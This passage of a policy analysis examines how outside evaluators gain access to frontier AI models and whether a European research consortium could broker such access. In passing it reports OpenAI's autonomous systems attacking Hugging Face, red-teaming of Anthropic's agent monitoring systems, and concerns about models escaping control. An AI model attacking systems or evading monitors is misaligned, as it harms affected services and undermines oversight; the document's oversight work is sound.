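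Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it was giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. A month later, OpenAI named four "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models.

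### Choosing and vetting researchers

Anthropic wants evaluators who know how tests of frontier models can go wrong, hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic decides who qualifies. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, each Transluce employee who takes part needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable because the models are unreleased, but a developer could also use it to keep out a critic, and nobody outside the company could check the reason.

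The evaluators have written their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In September 2026 more than a hundred people signed the Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with one, and whose pay does not depend on their findings.

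Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may also go easy on a company, hoping to be invited back. Evaluators can tighten the rules on jobs and donors themselves, but they cannot remove this incentive while the company controls the next invitation. A broker could remove it if it had a standing agreement with the company and chose the next evaluator itself.

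Expertise is harder to judge from a form. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said in October that reviewers need skills suited to the particular system. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has held a workshop on the subject and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

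These schemes are for evaluators, who study whether a model is dangerous. A linguist who wants to know how a model represents grammar has no comparable scheme to apply to. Developers have given academics free credits for the public interface, but anyone can buy that access. A broker for researchers in general would therefore need an open call, reviewers who can judge the science, and published reasons for refusal, all of which the current schemes lack.

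### How deep the access goes

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer combines with the user's text to produce an answer. A researcher can study the model's answers or examine its weights and the calculations that use them.

| Access | What a researcher can do | What worries the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send text and read the answers | Little, since anyone can buy this |
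| Raw reasoning | Read the working a model writes before it answers | Rivals could use it to train their own models |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples, for instance to see how easily its safety training comes undone | The altered model might help someone do harm |
| Internal activations | Record or change the numbers the model computes while working on an answer | The records can reveal how the model is built |
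| Weights on secured machines | Run almost any experiment and repeat earlier ones exactly | Anyone who copied the weights would have the model |

Researchers need no broker to study models whose developers publish the weights. For closed models, outside evaluators now commonly get raw reasoning. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, for the exercise described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026). Transluce will get raw reasoning from a handful of OpenAI models. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI models, mainly to help OpenAI's staff improve them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

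Access also varies by stage of development. OpenAI says outside groups have tested early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. But Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests shortly before release come too late. A company may use a model internally for a long time before selling it, and many risks depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo's main example is an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. Apollo says the cause arose much earlier in development, and that a test of the finished model could not have shown it.

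Under an agreement with OpenAI, METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can sample checkpoints, the versions of the model saved during training, and search the records for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it.

How close this comes to an employee's access is disputed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before holding substantive conversations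 with anyone other than approved employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

A broker would have to settle such disputes in a written scope for each project that covers the model versions, depth of access, records and staff. If researchers need more than the scope allows after they start, the developer still has to agree. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If a broker did the same for every project, researchers could compare developers, which is hard to do from single agreements.

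### Somewhere secure to work

Both companies have evaluators work on site with company devices, so the weights never leave the building and the developer can watch what happens to them. This works for METR, whose business is evaluation. A university lecturer in Athens would have to move to another continent for six weeks or four months, which most lecturers could not do.

A broker could adapt the safe rooms that social science archives use for confidential microdata. It could put a supervised terminal in Athens while the model stayed on the developer's servers. The developer would then have to accept a connection from outside its offices. Some experiments would still be awkward, because recording activations produces far more data than recording text, and the analysis has to run close to the model.

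A broker would be a target even if it never held any weights, since it would store transcripts, draft reports and passwords. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits, as METR (2026) reported in August. In May attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an entry point it had left open by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A new organisation with a small office would probably start with weaker security than METR had.

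### Secrets and dangerous findings

Anthropic says it withholds some information from the public because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, because it is commercially sensitive. A broker would need different procedures for each kind.

A finding is often dangerous only until someone fixes the fault. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In software security, the finder usually tells the owner, waits for an agreed period and then publishes. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include such "responsible disclosure periods". Some faults cannot be fixed, though. If a researcher discovered a cheap way to strip the safeguards from models whose weights are already public, waiting would not help, and someone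 would have to decide whether to publish the method at all.

Other findings call for immediate action by someone outside the company. Transluce will give its complete report to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can also bring complaints to it. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the same corporate group. The pilot's published terms provide no way for Transluce to report findings to a government. A broker whose members were governments would need a rule on when to inform them, and developers would want to know that rule before signing.

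Commercial secrets are another difficulty, because a broker would work with companies that compete with each other. METR already does, and in early 2026 it saw unreleased models from four rival developers in a single exercise. One careless remark could reveal to a company how a rival had solved a problem. The broker would have to keep each developer's files separate and restrict its employees from taking jobs at the companies they had studied. OpenAI's protocols already provide for "cool off periods" for assessors. Governments can also put secrets at risk, since a country with its own AI industry might want to see what the broker knows.

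### Who may publish and who may redact

Until autumn 2026, METR sometimes accepted quite restrictive terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led only to minor wording changes and some improvements in methodology. Such control did not prevent criticism. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic report, which found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from other sources.

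The October terms removed the veto, but Anthropic can still require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them. METR's first report under this access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

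The review that drew only on a company report was published in full, while the one based on deep access was published with much of its evidence removed. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but this difference is to be expected, because evaluators with deeper access see more that a company wants to hide.

In a partly redacted report, METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the acceleration. A British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the report and its redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, and acknowledged that this made METR's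 work hard for others to verify.

The published terms of three arrangements differ in detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can redact | Material in preset categories | Confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
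| What the evaluator may disclose about it | That redactions took place, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions in a meaningful way |
| Further limit | Anthropic decides what fits a category | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to use what employees told it | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

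Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits in public as essential. Explaining those limits helps readers judge how much weight to put on a conclusion but does not let them test it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks being able to test conclusions matters especially now, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can sign off a company's accounts because other auditors would apply the same rules. Without such rules, in Cotra's view, the evidence itself should be public.

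A broker could improve on the present terms in two ways, though it could not make a company publish its secrets. It could appoint a referee, bound to secrecy, to decide whether a passage falls into an agreed category, which the company now decides itself. It could also have two or three teams examine the same confidential material and publish where they disagree, which would give outsiders some check on any one team's judgement.

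### Paying for the computing

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI pays for computing, devices and desks. This is hard to avoid with closed models, since only the developer, or a cloud company working for it, has the machines that run them. The developer then also decides how much testing is possible. Solaiman points out that testing a complete AI agent, the model plus the software around it, remains expensive.

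A broker could buy the computing with public money. Researchers would then not depend on the company's generosity, but taxpayers would be paying the company under study. Alternatively, the broker could ask developers to contribute a fixed allowance of computing at the start of each year and divide it among projects. The second option seems better, provided that developers cannot cut the allowance after an unwelcome result. The allowance would not cover salaries for researchers or for the broker's technical staff.

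### Governments that test models

Several governments have institutes that test frontier models, including the UK's AI Security Institute. In 2024, by agreement with Anthropic, the British and American institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Developers trust such institutes with sensitive material partly because their staff can hold security clearances. But the institutes work on their own governments' questions, and academics elsewhere cannot submit projects to them.

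Their international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance on good practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Common methods would help a broker compare results, but the network's task is the science of evaluation, not arranging access for outsiders. Norway and Switzerland, which belong to CESSDA ERIC, are not members of the network.

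The EU can also compel access. Article 92 of its 2024 AI Act lets the Commission, through the AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents a company has supplied are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Commission needs to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation with a formal alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface through which other software uses the model. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models apply from 2 August 2026, and a company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

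No voluntary scheme gives outsiders such leverage. But the Commission's experts would work for a regulator, on its questions, and under confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets. The Act covers models that companies place on the EU market, so it is doubtful how far the power reaches models that a company uses only internally. The power could still help a broker indirectly, because a developer may prefer an orderly arrangement with outside researchers to a formal investigation.

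### Platform data as the nearest working system

The EU already has a procedure that makes companies open their records to researchers they did not choose. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants internal data, such as which videos a platform recommends to teenagers, applies to a national regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on the application, so the Irish regulator handles many of the largest companies.

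The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that the data will be secure. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU or the platform's measures against them. The request must be proportionate, and the results must be free to read. If the application meets these conditions, the coordinator sends the platform a reasoned request that specifies the data and how the researcher will access it, for example in a secure environment.

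The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, including trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides within another 15 days. Trade secrets are therefore a reason to change the terms of access, but the company does not make the final decision about them, whereas Anthropic does about its redactions.

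The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025 and give the coordinator up to 80 working days to deal with an application. An application filed that day could have waited until late February 2026 before the platform received a request, so research based on this route has had little time to appear. The first penalty came under a simpler provision of the same article, which gives researchers access to data already public on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which was obstructing this access. The researchers' right can be enforced, though doing so took a Commission investigation of about two years.

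The procedure would need changes to suit AI models. A platform can hand over a table of data once, but a researcher working on a model needs the developer's machines, and often its engineers, for weeks. The procedure's roughly 80 working days are also a large part of the time a model stays at the frontier. The Digital Services Act can compel unwilling companies because it is law, but a broker founded by agreement among governments would lack that power.

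The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, proposed adding an independent intermediary to this kind of system. In May 2022 its working group on access to platform data published a draft code of conduct for sharing personal data lawfully. Platforms had often cited data protection as a reason to refuse access. The intermediary would check research projects against the code, review the data and documentation that platforms supplied, and confirm that both sides had followed the rules. Neither the platform nor an overstretched regulator would have to judge the quality of a study. The 2025 rules let coordinators consult outside experts but do not set up such an intermediary.

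### Proposals for a broker of model access

The closest counterpart in AI is the clearinghouse proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Safety claims about AI systems now rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they select. The clearinghouse would accredit evaluators and provide funding, so that evaluators no longer depended on the companies they assessed for status and income. However, accreditation does not oblige developers to grant access, and the proposal concerns assurance more than open-ended research.

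Two older proposals start from what researchers need. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what kinds of access different studies need and recommended that developers build a research interface with deeper access than the public one. The developer would still decide who could use it. Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, addressed the problem of researchers who lose their accounts or fear a lawsuit because their tests break the terms of use. They asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith research, and suggested that independent institutions such as universities could approve the researchers. This would protect people who study models through the public interface, but deeper access would need a further agreement.

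Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The proposal will need careful reading because the company is helping to design its own scrutiny, but it will at least show which conditions a leading developer would accept. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. A broker would have this effect if it lent its name to shallow access.

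### Requirements for a host organisation

An organisation that hosted the broker would have to meet these requirements:

1. It can sign enforceable contracts with developers, most of them outside Europe, and with researchers' institutions in many countries.
2. It chooses researchers by published criteria for skill, security and independence. A developer may object to a person on stated security grounds but does not select the team.
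3. It can offer developers a reason to take part, whether a legal duty, pressure from regulators or a service they value.
4. It has technical staff who can negotiate access at every depth, from the public interface to weights on the developer's machines.
5. It can provide or rent secure workplaces in several countries.
6. It can keep a developer's secrets from rival developers, from its own member governments and, as far as the law allows, from courts and police.
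7. It has a procedure for dangerous findings, with fixed periods for repair and a clear rule on when governments are told.
8. It guarantees publication without a veto, limits redactions to agreed categories and has a referee who does not work for the developer.
9. It has steady money for staff and computing that no developer or single government can withdraw because of a result.
10. It bars its staff and reviewers from holding stakes in the companies concerned, and restricts moves between the two.
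11. It can approve a project within weeks and change its internal rules quickly as models change.
12. It can pay for, or insure against, the damage that a leak would cause.

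## Could an ERIC host the broker? A test against the rules

Suppose Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea and the United Kingdom set up the broker as an ERIC with its seat in the Netherlands. The ERIC could sign contracts with developers, hire engineers, rent secure rooms and buy insurance, as any company or foundation could. It would also have to meet the ERIC Regulation's conditions on membership, access, purpose and finances, which governments agreed on years before frontier models existed.

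### The broker as a research infrastructure

An ERIC's principal task must be to establish and operate a research infrastructure. The Council of the European Union defined this in Article 2 as facilities, resources and related services that scientists use for top-level research. The examples include archives, collections, computing and software, and end with "any other entity of a unique nature essential to achieve excellence in research". An infrastructure can also be "distributed", meaning an organised network of resources. A service that offers researchers secure terminals, computing time and vetted access to closed models fits this definition.

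The Commission's experts might object that such a broker operates nothing, because the models run on the developers' machines. CESSDA's hub does not operate the archives it links either, and the Commission still accepted CESSDA as a research infrastructure in 2017. But CESSDA's members together control those archives, whereas the broker's members would control none of the models. If the developers withdrew, the eight governments would keep only the broker's office and terminals.

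The application would be more convincing if the broker also ran its own services, which would continue even if a developer left. It could host models with published weights on machines large enough to run them, which many universities lack, and keep an archive of test results for researchers to reuse.

### What would bring developers in

Data archives also depend on voluntary deposits, but depositing takes a survey's makers little effort. They hand over a copy of the file, and the archive can then supply it for decades under the agreed terms. A developer keeps its model, so it would have to provide machines and engineers for as long as a project lasted, and it could end the project by closing an account.

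The regulation gives an ERIC no power over companies, so the broker could not require a developer to share a model, just as CESSDA cannot require a market research firm to share a survey. A legal duty to share models would have to come from another law. The EU could give vetted researchers a right of access to models, as it did for platform data, and name the broker as the body that arranges it. Without such a law, the Commission could still appoint the broker's staff as experts when it evaluates a model under the AI Act, although they would then be working on the Commission's questions.

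If developers had no legal duty to take part, the broker would have to offer something they want. A company could deal with one office instead of separate institutes in eight countries, and a favourable report would carry more weight if someone else had picked the evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI admitted outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026 though no law required it, so developers see some value in outside scrutiny. But both companies kept the right to approve who came in, which the broker would ask them to give up.

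### Open access and confidential testing

Article 4 requires an ERIC to grant "effective access" to researchers from EU member states and associated countries. That covers 50 countries, including those only partly associated, and eight of them would pay for the broker.

The broker could provide effective access while requiring security checks and proof of skill, even if it turned most applicants away. Excluding a whole country would be harder to justify. If a developer refused to deal with anyone from Egypt or Türkiye, both associated countries, a broker that applied the refusal would conflict with Article 4.

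Confidential safety testing is harder to fit within the rules. A team of six might spend four months on an unreleased model and publish a report with much of the evidence removed. Under the regulation's preamble, however, infrastructures should be "effectively open to the European research community at large", and Article 4 requires them to help spread the results of EU research. An ERIC that did only confidential testing would have few users and little to publish, so the Commission could reasonably conclude that it was an inspection service and reject the application.

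The broker could avoid this by making open research its main work. Most projects would come from public calls, concern models already on the market and end in ordinary publications. A smaller programme would handle unreleased models under stricter rules. This would suit the linguist who now has no scheme to apply to, but governments would be asking developers for something different. So far developers have given their deepest access to a few safety evaluators, whose findings help them, and they have less to gain from a study of grammar.

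### Which countries count as associated

Only EU states and associated countries count towards the three founders and the voting majority that an ERIC requires, so it matters whether the broker's non-EU members are associated countries.

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, has a budget of €93.5 billion. Some countries have joined only Pillar II, which accounts for €52.4 billion of that and funds projects on subjects such as climate, health and digital technology. EU Grants' *List of Participating Countries in Horizon Europe* (2026) shows Japan still under transitional arrangements in July. Japan became the 23rd associated country on 30 July, according to the European Commission's *Japan officially joins Horizon Europe* (2026).

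| Country | Part of Horizon Europe | Position in an ERIC |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Whole programme | Associated country |
| United Kingdom | All except a fund that invests in companies | Associated country |
| Canada | Pillar II, from the 2024 budget | Associated if part of the programme is enough |
| South Korea | Pillar II, from the 2025 budget | Associated if part of the programme is enough |
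| Japan | Pillar II, from the 2026 budget | Associated if part of the programme is enough |
| United States | None | Third country |

Article 2 of the regulation defines associated countries as those that contribute to "all or part" of the EU's research programmes. Canada, Japan and South Korea all pay into Pillar II, so they appear to qualify. There are two arguments against counting them. Horizon Europe funds research infrastructures from Pillar I, to which they do not contribute, and the preamble refers to "qualified" associated countries without explaining the word. The Commission does not appear to have ruled on the question, but the definition in Article 2 should outweigh the word "qualified" in the preamble.

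The eight-country broker would be lawful on either reading. France, Germany and the Netherlands satisfy the founding requirement by themselves. If Canada, Japan and South Korea counted as third countries, the three EU states, Norway and the United Kingdom would still hold five of the eight votes. They would keep their majority if the United States joined as a ninth member. A tenth member from a third country would leave them with only half the votes, and the members would then have to weight the votes or admit another EU state. With equal votes, the broker would not have qualified under the original 2009 regulation, which required EU states to hold a majority, because they would have had only three of the eight votes.

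Associated status is also temporary, because each agreement covers a particular programme, and the next one starts in 2028. In the current programme, the list did not show Norway's agreement as effective until October 2021, the United Kingdom's until December 2023 and Switzerland's until November 2025. The Commission seems to have tolerated such gaps. Its ERIC report of August 2023 counted the United Kingdom as associated four months before the list did, perhaps because the country was still paying for projects from the previous programme. Switzerland became a full member of CESSDA in June 2023 without being associated with Horizon Europe. Still, an EU seat is safer for the broker than one in London or Oslo.

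The number of possible members is growing. The Czech Academy of Sciences' *Australia will associate to Pillar II of Horizon Europe* (2026) reports that Australia will take part from 2027. The think tank CEPS (2026) expects India and Singapore to join too. Australia and Singapore both belong to the international network of institutes that test frontier models, so the broker could recruit members from that network.

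The United States has no such agreement. To join, it would have to agree to the same conditions as any other non-EU country, including the jurisdiction of the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which a US administration would probably find hard to accept. Membership would not bind American developers, but cooperation with the US government could help with export licences and security checks.

The European Social Survey has a looser arrangement that might suit the United States better. According to ESS ERIC's list of standing orders (2024), a country can take part in a survey round without being a member if it pays the contribution and agrees to follow the specification. Another order covers non-members attending meetings as "guests". The American government's testing institute could join the broker's projects one at a time in the same way, without a vote and without submitting to a European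 court as a member would.

### Secrets, export controls and liability

Since an ERIC has no immunity from courts or police, the broker's easiest protection is to hold very little. Model weights, transcripts and recorded activations could stay on the developers' servers, while the broker kept applications, contracts and finished reports. The Netherlands could add legal protection by statute, and developers would probably want that law in force before signing.

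The members are another risk, because the regulation does not specify whether their delegates to the assembly may see users' files. This omission does no harm in CESSDA, whose hub holds little confidential information, but in the broker a delegate from an industry ministry might want to learn how a foreign company trains its models. The statutes would have to bar delegates from project files and let them see only budgets, statistics and published reports. The broker would also want to stop its employees from moving straight to a developer's rival, but Dutch employment law would determine how long such a restriction could last.

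Export controls apply whatever the broker's legal form. US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even if it happens on a screen inside the United States. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May, days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule, but a later administration could introduce something similar. Using a model through a terminal in a safe room doesn't transfer its weights, but a researcher who receives recorded activations or technical documents may still be receiving controlled technology.

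The EU has its own controls on technology with both civil and military uses. If some of the broker's material fell under them, an existing general licence would cover most transfers from the Netherlands to Canada, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom. That licence does not cover South Korea, so the broker might need separate permission to send a Korean delegate the same report it sent the others.

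If a leak occurred, the developer could recover only what the broker owned or its insurance covered, unless the members had accepted a higher liability in the statutes. If each of the eight members accepted €5 million, the developer could claim up to €40 million more. That might still be far less than the secrets were worth, but it would show developers that the governments could lose money from a leak.

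### Speed and the rules on publication

If the eight governments applied in January 2027 and the procedure took the usual two to three years, the Commission would decide in 2029 at the earliest. Horizon Europe would have ended by then, and the five non-EU members would need new agreements to remain associated countries. Developers will also have replaced today's models several times. Until the decision, the broker would need a temporary organisation, as CESSDA had in its Norwegian company.

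An ERIC can move quickly once it exists. The European Commission reported that ERICs rapidly adapted their access procedures during the pandemic and set up fast-track services for COVID-19 research. The broker's assembly could not approve projects within weeks if it met twice a year, as CESSDA's does, so it would have to delegate that task to the director and a panel of reviewers. The assembly of the European Social Survey ERIC adopted such a delegation of authority to its director on 9 December 2013, 17 days after the Commission created the ERIC.

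The slow procedure for changing statutes could even help the broker, because it protects an ERIC's basic principles on user access, scientific evaluation and dissemination. The founders could write into these principles that no developer can veto a publication, that a referee decides disputed redactions and that governments learn of a dangerous finding only under stated conditions. A developer who disliked a report could not then persuade the assembly to change these rules at its next meeting. Details that depend on current technology, such as how many days a company gets to fix a fault, belong in internal rules that the assembly can change itself.

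### A budget for eight countries

The broker's budget depends mostly on how much computing the projects need. This estimate assumes 100 projects a year, of which 60 use a developer's ordinary interface at €20,000 each. The other 40 have deeper access to a model, and each uses 50 specialised chips for 1,000 hours. At €3 per chip-hour, that is €150,000 per project.

| Item | Assumption | Million euros a year |
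|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 people at €120,000 | 4.8 |
| Secure workplaces | One in each country at €150,000 | 1.2 |
| Computing, ordinary projects | 60 at €20,000 | 1.2 |
| Computing, deeper projects | 40 at €150,000 | 6.0 |
| Insurance, lawyers, security audits and travel | Lump sum | 1.8 |
| Total | | 15.0 |

The staff cost per person is 50% higher than at CESSDA's hub because the broker needs engineers and security specialists. That may still be too little to attract people whom AI companies also want to hire. The budget excludes the researchers' salaries, which their universities or national funders would pay, much as CESSDA's members pay for their own archives.

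The fees below follow CESSDA's formula, except that only the host pays a fixed sum, here €3 million from the Netherlands. The other seven countries split €12 million in proportion to GDP. Their combined GDP is about $20.1 trillion, so each pays about €597,000 per trillion dollars of GDP. The last column shows the fees if the deeper projects needed ten times as much computing, which would raise the total to €69 million.

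| Country | GDP in 2024, trillion dollars | Fee, million euros | Fee with ten times the computing for deeper projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (host) | 1.2 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 2.81 | 15.43 |
| Japan | 4.0 | 2.39 | 13.13 |
| United Kingdom | 3.6 | 2.15 | 11.82 |
| France | 3.2 | 1.91 | 10.51 |
| Canada | 2.2 | 1.31 | 7.22 |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 1.13 | 6.24 |
| Norway | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.64 |

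At €15 million, the broker would cost about seven times the CESSDA hub's 2025 income, and about a third as many countries would pay for it. Research ministries could still afford that. At €69 million, they would be negotiating over a major facility, which usually brings delays, and computing would take up almost nine tenths of the budget. Governments would learn more from a pilot that measured the computing used by about ten projects than from any further planning.

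Equal votes would be more contentious here than in CESSDA. The five countries with the lowest fees could outvote the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, which would contribute 55% of the money. If Japan left, the fees of the other six members that pay by GDP would rise by 25%, and Germany's would reach €3.50 million. The broker would have to sign long computing contracts, so the 24 months' notice that the European Social Survey requires for leaving would suit it better than CESSDA's six.

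### Selling evaluations

The broker could lower these fees by selling evaluations to developers. Ten a year at €500,000 each would bring in €5 million, a quarter of a €20 million income. Earning half its income this way would clearly break the regulation's limit on economic activities, but it is unclear whether earning a quarter would.

The broker's independence matters more than the legal limit. A company that paid for an evaluation would expect a say in its timing and subject, and would be paying the organisation that decides which critics may examine its models. The broker would do better to leave paid evaluations to the firms and nonprofits that already offer them. The European Commission's 2023 review also mentions spin-off companies as a possible source of revenue, but leaves unresolved how an ERIC can own one without weakening its status.

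Evaluations for the Commission's AI Office would be less of a conflict, because the customer would be a regulator. But developers might then see the broker as part of the enforcement system and stop cooperating voluntarily. Unless a law obliged them to cooperate, the broker would have to choose between working for the regulator and keeping the developers' goodwill.

### Developers' donations

A company cannot join an ERIC, but CESSDA's statutes allow the hub to accept donations, and the broker could copy that clause. Computing would be the easiest thing for developers to donate, since they own the machines and spare capacity costs them less than the market price.

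If developers donated all the computing in the first budget, worth €7.2 million, the seven countries that pay by GDP would share €4.8 million instead of €12 million, and Germany's fee would fall from €2.81 million to €1.12 million. After a few years, ministries would have spent the savings on something else. If the developers then withdrew the donation, those seven fees would have to rise to two and a half times their level in a single year, or the broker would have to cancel its projects. Developers would have influence over the broker even without a vote in the assembly, because delegates would remember the size of the donation whenever they discussed a report that was awkward for a developer. If deeper projects used ten times as much computing, donations would cover 89% of the budget.

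A developer could also steer research without threatening anyone. It might offer plenty of time on an old model but little on a new one, or plenty for studies of how people use chatbots but none for studies of deception. Each offer would look like a gift, and a researcher who accepted it would have done nothing wrong.

The members could reduce the danger with a few rules:

- Developers pay for or reserve a year's computing before the broker selects that year's projects.
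- The donations go into a common pool, and the reviewers decide how to use it.
- No developer supplies more than a fixed share, perhaps a tenth, of the broker's income.
- The broker publishes every donation and every refusal.
- The members build up a reserve that covers a year of computing.

The one-tenth limit would let each developer give €1.5 million, so five donors could still cover the €7.2 million. If they acted together, they would have the same influence as a single donor, so the broker would need the reserve, which would have to be about three times the size of CESSDA's. The founders should also put the ban on earmarked donations in the basic principles of scientific evaluation, which the assembly cannot change on its own.

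### When the form would work

The case for an ERIC is that it gives researchers and governments stable terms without a treaty. Eight countries, five of them outside the EU, could found the broker with equal votes and a seat that every EU state must recognise. Researchers elsewhere in Europe could apply, and neither a change of government in one country nor a complaint from one company could alter the guarantees on publication. Officials and funders have also had more than fifteen years to learn how the form works. CESSDA's *ERIC Forum calls for stronger role for research infrastructures in FP10* (2026) reports that the ERIC Forum, the association of these consortia, called in June for fuller use of the infrastructure they already have (FP10 is the EU's next research programme). The Forum speaks for its own members, but its argument has some merit, since the broker could rent safe rooms from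 GESIS and the UK Data Service instead of building its own.

An existing ERIC could even take on the work. CESSDA already has five of the eight countries as members and some experience with confidential data. But a new task would need the Commission's approval through the same procedure used to found an ERIC, so the countries might save little time. The broker would also have seven times the budget of the hub that ran it, and delegates who joined to look after survey data would have to supervise an AI organisation. A separate ERIC that rents CESSDA's facilities seems more sensible.

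The case against using an ERIC is that it mainly helps governments cooperate with each other, and governments don't hold the models. A voluntary broker would negotiate with a handful of companies, most of them American, and its legal form would give it little bargaining power. The application would take years of work on statutes, seats and fees, while a few evaluators with good contracts could start next month. The resulting organisation would have no immunity, and its duty of open access would be hard to reconcile with secret testing.

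The case for an ERIC is much stronger if the EU or the members oblige developers to grant access, because companies could not decline and someone would have to vet thousands of potential applicants fairly. An ERIC would also require open research as its main work, a temporary body for the years before the Commission's decision, and a host that protects the broker's files by law. If access remains voluntary and consists mostly of confidential tests of unreleased models, or if the United States has to be a full member, applying for an ERIC would waste governments' time.

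The eight governments could find out what terms developers would accept before there is a law or anyone drafts statutes. They could send two or three developers a short model contract that covers selection by the broker, a referee for redactions and a year of prepaid computing. If none of the companies would sign it, an ERIC would not change their minds.

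## Other legal forms compared

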